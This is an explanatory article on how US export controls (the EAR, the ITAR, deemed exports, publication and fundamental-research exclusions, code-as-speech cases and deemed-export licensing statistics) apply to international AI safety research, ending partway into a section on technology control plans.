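# US export controls and international AI safety research: foreign researchers, model weights and military AI

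## How sharing knowledge can count as an export

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send from one country to another. US export controls cover goods, such as weapons and advanced computer chips, and knowledge, such as designs, computer code and technical advice. A scientist can export knowledge by emailing it abroad. Under US law, a scientist can also export it by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, which lawyers call a "deemed export". AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, come from many countries and often work across borders, so these rules affect what they can share with one another.

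Take an American laboratory that has built a new AI model and has not yet released it. A postdoctoral researcher there, a Chinese citizen on a US visa, is looking for ways around the model's safeguards. A colleague at the AI Security Institute in London, the British government body that tests advanced models, wants to work on the same model. The example is imaginary, but researchers who work together like this might want to exchange any of the following:

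- Published papers, which let anyone check a method or build on it.
- Unpublished findings, such as a message describing a new way past a safeguard. Publication can take months, and the developer needs to know sooner. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish in full.
- Source code, meaning the programs that train a model or run tests on it. Small differences in how two teams set up a test can change the score, so a second team needs the code to repeat the first team's work.
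- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings.
- Remote access, where a tester sends questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This is enough for many tests of how a model behaves, though usually not for studying its insides.
- Results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, say, or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

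American export law has no category for safety research. How the law treats each item on this list depends on whether the item is technology, software or a service, and on which of two sets of regulations applies to it.

### Two sets of regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the rules for civilian and "dual-use" items, meaning things with civilian uses that also have military, terrorist or police ones. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the rules for weapons and other military items. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, sets out the lines of authority behind them:

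| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) |
| Department | Commerce | State |
| Agency in charge | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls |
| List of controlled items | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List |

The Treasury runs a separate system of sanctions, aimed at particular countries, companies and people.

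The EAR covers some military items as well as civilian ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that set most of the definitions below, that the government had moved many types of military item from the ITAR to the EAR. Still, an AI model built for general use would normally fall under the Commerce Department's EAR, and one built to guide a missile under the State Department's ITAR.

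### Export, reexport and release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, first defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States. The method makes no difference. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for researchers, lists emails, video sessions and cloud downloads alongside physical parcels. If the laboratory emails its test code to London, it has exported the code.

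A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item that is still subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the London institute sends the laboratory's code to a partner in Tokyo, that is a reexport, and American law can apply even though no American takes part. A change of user or purpose within Britain is called a "transfer (in-country)".

A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS recognises two kinds of release. In the first, a foreign person inspects something, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code. In the second, people exchange the technology or code in speech or writing. Stony Brook University's laboratory guide, *Deemed Exports*, gives everyday examples such as technical discussions, training sessions and equipment demonstrations.

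An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or code. In 2016 BIS explained that a person who briefly sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to build one, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. So if the Chinese postdoc has an account on a server that holds controlled code but never opens the files, there has been no release. This gives the laboratory little protection, since opening one file may count as a release.

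Under the EAR, a person needs authorisation to give someone a password if they know that doing so would lead to an unauthorised release. The ITAR are stricter, because the possibility of access is enough. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, a person needs authorisation to give a foreigner any access information that "can cause or enable" access to technical data (the ITAR's term for controlled military know-how) in unencrypted form.

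BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if the files are end-to-end encrypted, the encryption meets federal standards, and nobody deliberately stores the files in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A laboratory can therefore keep a backup encrypted this way on a server in Ireland without exporting it.

A "deemed reexport" is the equivalent of a deemed export outside the United States, for example, when the London institute shows controlled American code to an Indian member of its staff. BIS exempts some of these releases. Stony Brook University uses the term more loosely, for one foreign researcher sharing controlled material with another on the same project. Under BIS's wording, the release has to happen abroad, so a second release on an American campus is another deemed export.

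### Who counts as foreign

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies, international organisations, and foreign governments and their agencies. The London institute is therefore a foreign person, whatever passports its staff hold, and so is the postdoc on a visa. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person, so the laboratory can show that colleague its technology without making a deemed export.

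Under the EAR, a deemed export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, according to the text on CustomsMobile, it goes to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. If a researcher born in China has since become a Canadian citizen and given up Chinese nationality, a release to that researcher is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

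The EAR's test is simpler but not always easy to apply. When BIS put it into the regulations in 2016, four commenters raised problems with deemed exports, particularly the difficulty of establishing whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but put the question off as too broad for that rule.

Hiring a foreigner is not in itself an export. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that nationality alone never creates a deemed export, and that most university research involves no deemed exports because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded from the rules.

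### Technology, source code and compiled code

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. BIS defines it as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a conversation. Information outside this definition is generally not subject to the EAR.

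This limit is important for safety research, but it is not sharp. A table showing that a model refused 90 per cent of dangerous requests is probably not needed to build or run the model, but a description of the training method that raised the figure from 60 per cent may well be. Researchers who discuss a result at any length tend to discuss the method too.

Source code is a program as people write it. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as a file of machine-readable instructions for the computer's processor. Most software reaches its users as object code.

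BIS limits deemed exports to technology and source code, and explicitly excludes object code, the compiled form of a program. It treats source code as technology for this purpose because someone who reads it can learn how the program works and how to write another like it. Someone with only the compiled program can run it but would find its instructions very hard to read. The laboratory could therefore give the postdoc a compiled program without making a deemed export. Sending the same program to London would be an ordinary export of software, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States.

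AI researchers may benefit less from this carve-out than other programmers because they write much of their code in Python, which people usually share and run as source code. Model weights also fit the scheme badly. They are long lists of numbers that nobody can read like source code, but no compiler produced them. BIS classified them as technology when it wrote a control on them in January 2025.

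### Advice and remote access

The two sets of regulations differ most in how they treat assistance. BIS explained in 2016 that the EAR do not control services as such, with narrow exceptions for work connected with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons, and for servicing an item involved in a violation. The current EAR also restrict Americans' activities involving nuclear explosives and some military-intelligence work. Outside those areas, the EAR apply to any goods, software or technology transferred, but not to the assistance itself.

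The ITAR control assistance directly. *§ 120.32 Defense service*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines a defense service to include helping or training foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, in the design, development, testing or use of defense articles. An American who teaches the London colleague how to test a military AI system may therefore need permission, even if the American shares no documents.

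Remote access to a civilian model gets the more lenient treatment. When the London colleague sends questions to a model on American servers, the weights and code stay on those servers and only the answers leave the country. Under the EAR, that looks much more like a service than an export of the model, although an answer could itself contain controlled technology. But remote access is not always exempt from controls. A June 2026 order cut foreign nationals off from two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

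### The questions in a licensing decision

Suppose the laboratory wants to share the source code of one of its tests with both colleagues. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* lays out the order in which to work through the EAR. Condensed, and leaving out the steps for foreign-made goods, it goes like this:

1. Is the code covered? If another agency, such as the State Department, has exclusive control of it, that agency's rules apply instead. Published code is normally outside the EAR, and so are research results that the researchers intend and are free to publish.
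2. What is it? The laboratory looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the code. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes goes into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS to do it, but a mistaken classification does not excuse them from needing a licence.
3. Where is it going? Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The laboratory checks those reasons against a chart of countries, where an X means that the export needs a licence. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have separate embargo rules. In a deemed export, the foreign person's country takes the place of the destination.
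4. Who will receive it, and what will they do with it? BIS bars or restricts dealings with certain people and organisations, and exports for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction. These checks apply to EAR99 items as well.
5. Does an exception apply? A License Exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence, under stated conditions. Exceptions can overcome an X on the chart, but generally not a prohibition that rests on the recipient or the purpose. If none fits, the laboratory has to apply to BIS for a licence.

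An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. In practice, whether it needs one often depends on the third step. An entry may have an X for China and none for Britain. The laboratory could then send its code to Britain without a licence, yet need one to show the same code to the postdoc down the corridor.

The ITAR starts from a stricter rule. The exporter determines whether the US Munitions List covers the item or technical data, and can ask the State Department for a formal ruling if this is unclear. If the list covers it, the regulations require a licence for any oral, visual or documentary disclosure to a foreign person, in person or by telephone, unless they expressly exempt it. The recipient's country and the intended use mainly affect whether an exemption applies and whether the department will approve a licence. The British colleague, like the Chinese one, would need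 to qualify for an exemption or wait for a licence.

BIS can impose sanctions on anyone who violates the EAR's general prohibitions or the terms of a licence. Wilful violations of export controls carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to the website PolicyRisk.

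## How open research was exempted, 1982 to 2016

Most university research needs no review beyond the first step of a licensing decision, because the EAR exempt published information and research intended for publication. The policy behind these exemptions developed in the early 1980s, during a debate over whether American universities were leaking military technology to the Soviet Union.

### The Corson report

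In March 1982 the Defense Department and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, agreed to set up a panel on the question. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report.

Senior officials had been making alarming speeches. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network in the West to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" for formulas, patents and blueprints, and thought that academics' dislike of regulation made its work easier. According to the National Academies, the government had also told university researchers on military microelectronics contracts that export controls would apply to their results. It had abruptly refused to allow some foreign scientists' visits, and scientists had withdrawn papers from international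 meetings at short notice because the government insisted.

The panel's 19 members came from universities, technology companies and past administrations, and intelligence officials gave them secret briefings. Their terms of reference listed artificial intelligence, cryptology and high-speed integrated circuits among the fields they might examine.

The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it directly military, and that some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. But it found that very little of the loss came through universities and open scientific communication. It argued that controls on science would harm American research, because researchers depend on one another's drafts, seminars and criticism. The controls would also not keep secrets for long, since the Soviet Union had many other sources, some beyond American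 jurisdiction. The National Academies therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", on the grounds that the country would be safer if its scientists kept making discoveries faster than its rivals could copy them.

The panel did worry about one kind of leak, in which a visitor who spends a long time on a research project picks up know-how that no published paper contains. The deemed export rules now address this kind of transfer.

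The panel recommended no restrictions at all on a field of university research unless the technology met every one of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
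- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel said the government should consider classifying government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products soon. For the few cases that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, it proposed written agreements. These could bar citizens of named countries from a government-funded project, or give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not require, changes to a manuscript. The panel did not want the government to use the EAR or the ITAR for these cases.

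### The 1985 directive

President Reagan took a simpler approach in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a directive of 21 September 1985 known as NSDD-189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. This means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

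Under the directive, the results of such research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and each agency has to decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant. A professor should therefore know from the start whether the work is secret. If it is not, the agency may not restrict how the professor conducts or reports it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

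Scientists were mostly relieved. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial from that autumn, called the directive a milestone in a dispute dating back to a 1976 Defense Department advisory report. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive's closing words about statutes leave a good deal of room for restrictions, because the EAR and the ITAR are based on statutes.

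The directive also does little directly for much of AI safety research. It covers only federally funded work, so it doesn't apply to a company that studies its own models with its own money. Such a company, and in practice most universities, must rely on the exemptions in the EAR.

### Published information

The current wording dates from a 2016 rule on definitions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its proposal for that rule, BIS described the exclusions for published information and fundamental research as long-standing positions that it would maintain.

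Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Authors can publish through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, an open conference or a public website. Published items are not subject to the EAR, so nobody needs to determine their export classification or check the country chart.

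This applies to software as well as papers, so a developer that posts its test code or model weights for anyone to download and share has normally taken them outside the EAR. Giving the weights only to selected researchers who promise not to pass them on does not count as publishing them.

The exemption can apply before publication. Authors may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, conference organisers, or researchers conducting fundamental research, provided they intend to make the material public if it is accepted. The American laboratory in the earlier example can therefore email its London colleague a draft of a paper they are writing together about a way past a model's safeguards. If nobody plans to publish the method, this exemption does not apply, and the laboratory has to look at what the email contains.

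### Fundamental research

The other exemption covers work that is not yet a manuscript. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out its terms. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, in a field where people ordinarily publish their results and share them broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them.

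A doctoral thesis could qualify under either exemption. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a thesis that was not readily available in the university library was not "publicly available", and sending a copy abroad could require a licence. But if the research behind it was fundamental, the thesis was not subject to the EAR, wherever it was kept.

The definition does not require a university or a federal grant, so a company's safety team can do fundamental research if it works openly and plans to publish. But once the company decides to keep a result proprietary or restricted, that result becomes subject to the EAR if it is of a type the regulations cover. The same difficulty arises when researchers withhold a finding because it is dangerous.

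Research counts as "intended to be published" only if the researchers are free to publish it without restriction, so a sincere plan to write a paper is not enough. Many sponsors want to see a paper before it is published, and whether this affects the exemption depends on what they can do after reading it.

| Term in the contract or grant | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Review solely to protect patent rights, with only a temporary delay | None |
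| Sponsor checks only that the paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information it supplied | None |
| A federal agency or federally funded research centre reviews its own scientists' papers under its own system | None |
| General reminder that export control laws apply | None |
| Sponsor may refuse permission to publish | Ends it while the restriction lasts |
| Sponsor limits which nationalities may join the team | Usually ends it |

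Berkeley Lab and BIS differ on the last row. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory, rules out the exemption for any project that limits its team by citizenship or gives a sponsor the right to approve publication. BIS is a little more lenient with work that the US government funds. If an agency has imposed a citizenship limit, the results can still qualify, provided that the researchers have met all of the agency's security conditions and are free to publish. A cautious university will refuse any clause that sets such a limit.

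The exemption covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a university a controlled computer, confidential design documents or unpublished source code, those items keep whatever controls they had before, however open the project is. Stony Brook University warns its researchers that this applies to equipment, sponsors' proprietary technology and controlled software. The ITAR have their own, narrower exemption for fundamental research.

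### How a project loses the exemption

Suppose a university team studies interpretability, which means working out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. The team uses a model whose weights anyone can download. A public funder pays for the work and sets no conditions on publication. One member is a Chinese doctoral student on a visa, and another researcher works at the AI Security Institute in London.

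At this stage, nothing in the project needs an export license, because the weights are published and the team's code and methods come from fundamental research that it is free to publish. The student can read all of the code, and the team can send it to London months before the paper appears.

In the second year, an AI company offers to pay for a larger study. Its draft contract includes a harmless clause giving it 30 days to check each paper for confidential information it has supplied. The company's lawyers then add a sentence barring the university from publishing results without the company's written consent.

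If the university signs, the results of the new study are no longer "intended to be published", even though the company has promised to be reasonable and has never refused consent. The team then has to classify its new code and technical methods before it shows them to the student or sends them to London.

Perhaps nobody needs a licence, or perhaps the team needs one to show the code to the student but not to send it to London. The papers from the first year remain published, and if the company later gives up its right of consent, the new results become exempt as well.

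Suppose instead that the company had kept to the harmless clause but supplied the weights of an unreleased model. The team's findings would still be exempt, but the weights would not be, because they came from the company. The university would need to know how the company classified them before the student opened the file.

### Encryption code in the courts

BIS wrote these exemptions, and an agency can exclude a type of software from them. The government excluded encryption software in the 1990s, and two academics challenged the rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

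As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. When he asked whether he could publish them, the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition under the ITAR and that he needed a licence for all three. The department dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

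In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the ITAR to the EAR, but the restrictions largely remained. Under the new rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. The exceptions for publicly available software and fundamental research did not apply. Bernstein could print his source code in a book without a licence but needed one to hand over the same code on a floppy disk.

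The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. In her view, the code was protected speech even though it could also make a computer do something. The licensing scheme was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow.

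The scheme also had serious procedural faults. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Once they referred an application to the president, no deadline applied, and no court could review the final decision.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but he thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech because most people who export it want to send a working tool.

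In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch 2016), a history of the case, says the government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The withdrawn opinion is still influential but not binding.

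The second case has more legal weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs were controlled. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but told him an electronic copy might need a licence.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It said that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it, and national security could outweigh the interest in speech. The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules, but returned the case to the lower court because the rules had changed since that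 court's ruling.

Some of the special treatment remains. Published encryption source code must meet extra conditions before it falls outside the EAR, and since 2020 the EAR have also covered certain online files for 3D-printing guns.

### Whether model weights are speech

Opponents of possible government limits on publishing model weights already cite these cases. In 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which campaign for an open internet, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and apply the most demanding constitutional test to limits on publishing it. That overstates the record, because the Sixth Circuit described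 a less demanding test and the opinion in Bernstein's favour no longer has any force.

The main argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that people do not use them to talk to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, pointed out that a programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and see what they mean. On this view, weights are much closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise classed the distribution of weights as conduct.

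Rozenshtein argued that model weights do not become speech just because researchers can learn a great deal from them without reading them directly. He drew on the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to the Junger ruling, which was that everything conveys information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

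The reply works well against a company that releases a finished model for people to use, but it seems less decisive against an interpretability researcher who alters a small model to demonstrate a finding and publishes the weights with the paper. Judge Fletcher relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code, and the version of Snuffle that Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. A researcher whose weights were plainly part of a scientific argument would have a better case than most. Rozenshtein also allowed for rare cases in which distributing weights expresses some other message, such as opposition to AI regulation, but the government could still win those cases if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech.

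Another argument is based on what models produce. Barthold (2026) argued in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive information from AI systems, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. If so, a ban on distributing weights might cut people off from protected material. But as Rozenshtein noted, most people use AI models through a website or an app and never need the weights. The argument therefore supports a right to use models more than a right to hold copies of them.

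The most recent appeals ruling on code makes it harder to argue that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. In 2018, New Jersey banned giving files for 3D-printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued and lost in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", as quoted in Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026), and found that the company had not shown its files were anything more. Under that test, someone who wanted to publish weights would first have to explain what the weights express.

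In April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, leaving in place its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). That August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, or whether the code's author must show further signs of expression.

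## Licences for foreign nationals in US laboratories, 1994 to 2026

A laboratory that keeps its technology confidential cannot rely on the exemptions for open research. If the technology is on the control list, the laboratory may need a government licence before a particular foreign colleague can see it.

The rule took its present form in 1994. Before then, releasing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export only if the person releasing it knew or intended that it would leave the country. The Commerce Department dropped that condition, so the release alone counted as an export. Even if the Chinese postdoc in the imaginary laboratory plans to stay in California for good, any controlled technology the postdoc learns there legally counts as an export to China.

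BIS considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It therefore treats a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada as Canadian, and the laboratory may need no licence.

### Applying for a licence

Before applying for a licence, the laboratory checks whether a License Exception fits. Some exceptions let it release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security analysis of how AI companies should handle foreign staff. For example, an Indian engineer can receive some technology that BIS controls for national security reasons after promising in writing not to pass it on to nationals of China and certain other countries.

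No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, although China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. American companies may, however, share most encryption technology and source code with their own foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, for internal use.

If no exception fits, the employer applies to BIS for a licence. Each application covers one person and describes the technology, the work the person will do with it and the employer's safeguards. It also includes the person's résumé, which officials study for signs that the person might pass the technology on.

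BIS seeks recommendations from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and from intelligence agencies where appropriate. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a joint Operating Committee, then to a more senior one if necessary. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases of all kinds that year, and 45 went on to the senior committee. The government is supposed to resolve an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days.

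BIS can approve the application, refuse it or return it without action, for instance if it is incomplete or no licence was needed. An approval covers only the technology it names, and BIS can make it conditional on safeguards. If the employee later moves to a project with different controlled technology, the employer may have to apply again. Once the employee gets a green card, the employer no longer needs a licence for them.

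While the application is pending, the employer must keep the employee away from the controlled work. The postdoc could start the job, read published papers and run uncontrolled code, but could not join a meeting where colleagues discuss a controlled design. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, put the maximum civil fine for a mistake at $374,000 or more per violation under the EAR, and at more than $1.2 million under the ITAR.

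### The visa form

Many employers have to consider export controls before a foreign worker arrives. To sponsor someone for an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, a company files Form I-129 with the immigration service. Since 2011 the form has required the employer to certify either that it needs no export licence to release its technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until it has the licence.

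Upadhyay, an immigration lawyer, warned companies not to treat the Form I-129 certification as a formality, because it gives the government a record of what they claimed. The certification also applies to transfers within a company and to scientists of "extraordinary ability". Students and most exchange visitors come on visas that do not involve Form I-129. The deemed-export rule still applies to them, but nobody has to sign anything about it, so a university can easily overlook the rule.

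To sign the form honestly, an employer has to know how the regulations classify its technology. It can work this out itself or ask BIS for an official answer, which may take much longer than getting a licence. BIS took an average of 201 days to answer classification requests in fiscal 2023, up from 141 days the year before, as reported in BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*. An employer that wants someone to start next month will have to rely on its own lawyers to classify the technology.

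### How many people apply

BIS publishes little about deemed exports. The most recent separate statistics BIS lists cover 2018 to 2022, and its annual reports since then give only totals for licences of every kind. BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* has the worldwide number of deemed-export applications for those five years, along with the outcomes for Indian nationals:

| Year | Applications, all nationalities | Applications, Indian nationals | Approved | Returned without action | Refused |
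|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 969 | 93 | 79 | 14 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,308 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1,207 | 103 | 92 | 11 | 0 |
| 2021 | 924 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,457 | 112 | 102 | 9 | 1 |

Even in 2022, the busiest of these years, deemed exports made up less than 4 per cent of the applications BIS reviewed. The number of deemed-export cases has not grown much over the decades. BIS processed 1,016 in fiscal 2002, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*.

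About two-fifths of the applications in 2020 were for Chinese nationals. BIS refused only 3 of these 482, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). It refused only one application for an Indian national in five years, but returned about one in seven of the Indian applications without action. Some of the employers whose applications were returned may have learned that they needed no licence, while others may have had to reapply.

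For waiting times, the only recent figures cover all licence applications, most of which concern goods:

| Period | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days |

In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85 per cent of applications, returned 13 per cent and refused 2 per cent. The latest report, BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, has no such breakdown.

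In a July letter to the head of BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed the slowdown on the current leadership and noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff. BIS had already pointed out in its annual report that 62 days is well inside the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown had held up reviews. Neither explanation fits the timing very well, because most of the increase had happened by 2024, before the shutdown and before the current administration took office.

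The average may also understate how long BIS takes, because it covers only the applications that officials have finished processing. The letter cites reports that BIS has held some routine applications indefinitely.

Chinese nationals can probably expect a longer wait for a licence than most. The South China Morning Post's *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China* reported an average of 77 days for China-related applications of all kinds in fiscal 2022, about twice the overall average. Nobody has published a separate figure for deemed exports.

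### What the official reviews found

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general examined how BIS ran the deemed-export system and how well companies and universities complied with it. The inspector general concluded that the controls might not stop sensitive technology from reaching countries of concern. A particular objection was to the nationality test, under which someone born in Iran or China who had become a Canadian citizen could see controlled technology on the same terms as any other Canadian. The inspector general wanted BIS to consider country of birth as well.

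Another proposal, from the inspector general, was to change one word in a BIS definition. BIS defined the "use" of an item as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling *and* refurbishing it, so a student who only learned to operate a controlled instrument did not normally receive "use" technology. Changing "and" to "or" might have required universities to get licences for foreign students to run equipment already in their laboratories.

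BIS sought comment on these proposals during fiscal 2005, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2005*. The proposals alarmed universities. COGR's *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls*, a background paper from an association of research universities, treated them as tightening rules that already directly affected campus research. In 2006 BIS dropped the country-of-birth proposal and kept the existing definition of "use".

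BIS also set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The committee held public meetings, heard from universities, companies and security officials, and reported in December 2007. It found that the system no longer served its purpose, because much advanced research now took place abroad and foreign scientists did much of the research in America. It recommended that the government guard fewer technologies but protect them better. It also proposed a "trusted" status for organisations with good safeguards, which could then share technology among their staff more freely.

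On nationality, though, the committee partly agreed with the inspector general. It thought a person's most recent nationality was too weak an indicator of their loyalties, and that officials should also consider where the person had been born and lived, and what they had done there. BIS asked for comments on some of these recommendations and created a standing committee on emerging technology, but never rebuilt the system as Augustine's committee had proposed. In 2016 it wrote the most-recent-nationality test into the regulations.

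This was a sensible choice for a rule that employers have to apply themselves, because a personnel office can check a passport but can hardly judge a life history. A country-of-birth rule would also have treated people who left China or Iran as children as though they had never left. The inspector general's worry was reasonable too, because a new passport does not end someone's ties to their old country. Officials reviewing an individual licence application can consider such ties, but only if the person needs a licence.

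The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Commerce and State Departments in *Export Controls* (2006) to assess where universities were vulnerable and to give them better guidance. The report cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive American technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost".

The two departments' guidance was still a problem fourteen years later, when GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) found that it did not address the issues most relevant to universities. GAO's auditors visited nine universities and examined how they complied with export controls. Most of the universities nonetheless had robust practices in four areas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020), a law firm's summary of the report.

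One university official told GAO that it was hard to explain a deemed export to researchers who work in an open academic setting, according to Radical Compliance's *Report Flags Higher Ed, Deemed-Export Issues*. Officials at two universities had similar trouble explaining the ITAR's "defense service", because researchers do not think of their work as a service. Nine universities are too few to represent the whole country, but even people whose job is export compliance found these concepts hard to explain. The State Department's guidelines left out risk assessments because the department assumed exporters already did them.

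The main change afterwards was closer contact between universities and investigators, which did not alter who needs a licence. In 2022 BIS started an Academic Outreach Initiative with 20 institutions whose research it considered risky, and assigned a special agent to each. By the end of fiscal 2023 the initiative covered 29 institutions. GAO (2022) made eight recommendations to help the Commerce Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security decide which universities most needed such attention, and all three agreed.

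### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is a written procedure for keeping controlled technology away from people not authorised to see it. Employers use these plans while a licence application is pending, as a condition of a licence, or to avoid needing a licence by keeping a foreign colleague's work separate from the controlled technology. At Stony Brook University, for instance, the research security office draws them up with the university's researchers.

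Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for. In the imaginary laboratory, suppose that one team is designing a controlled chip while the Chinese postdoc studies model safeguards down the corridor. The plan might work like this:

| Element | In the laboratory |
|---|---|
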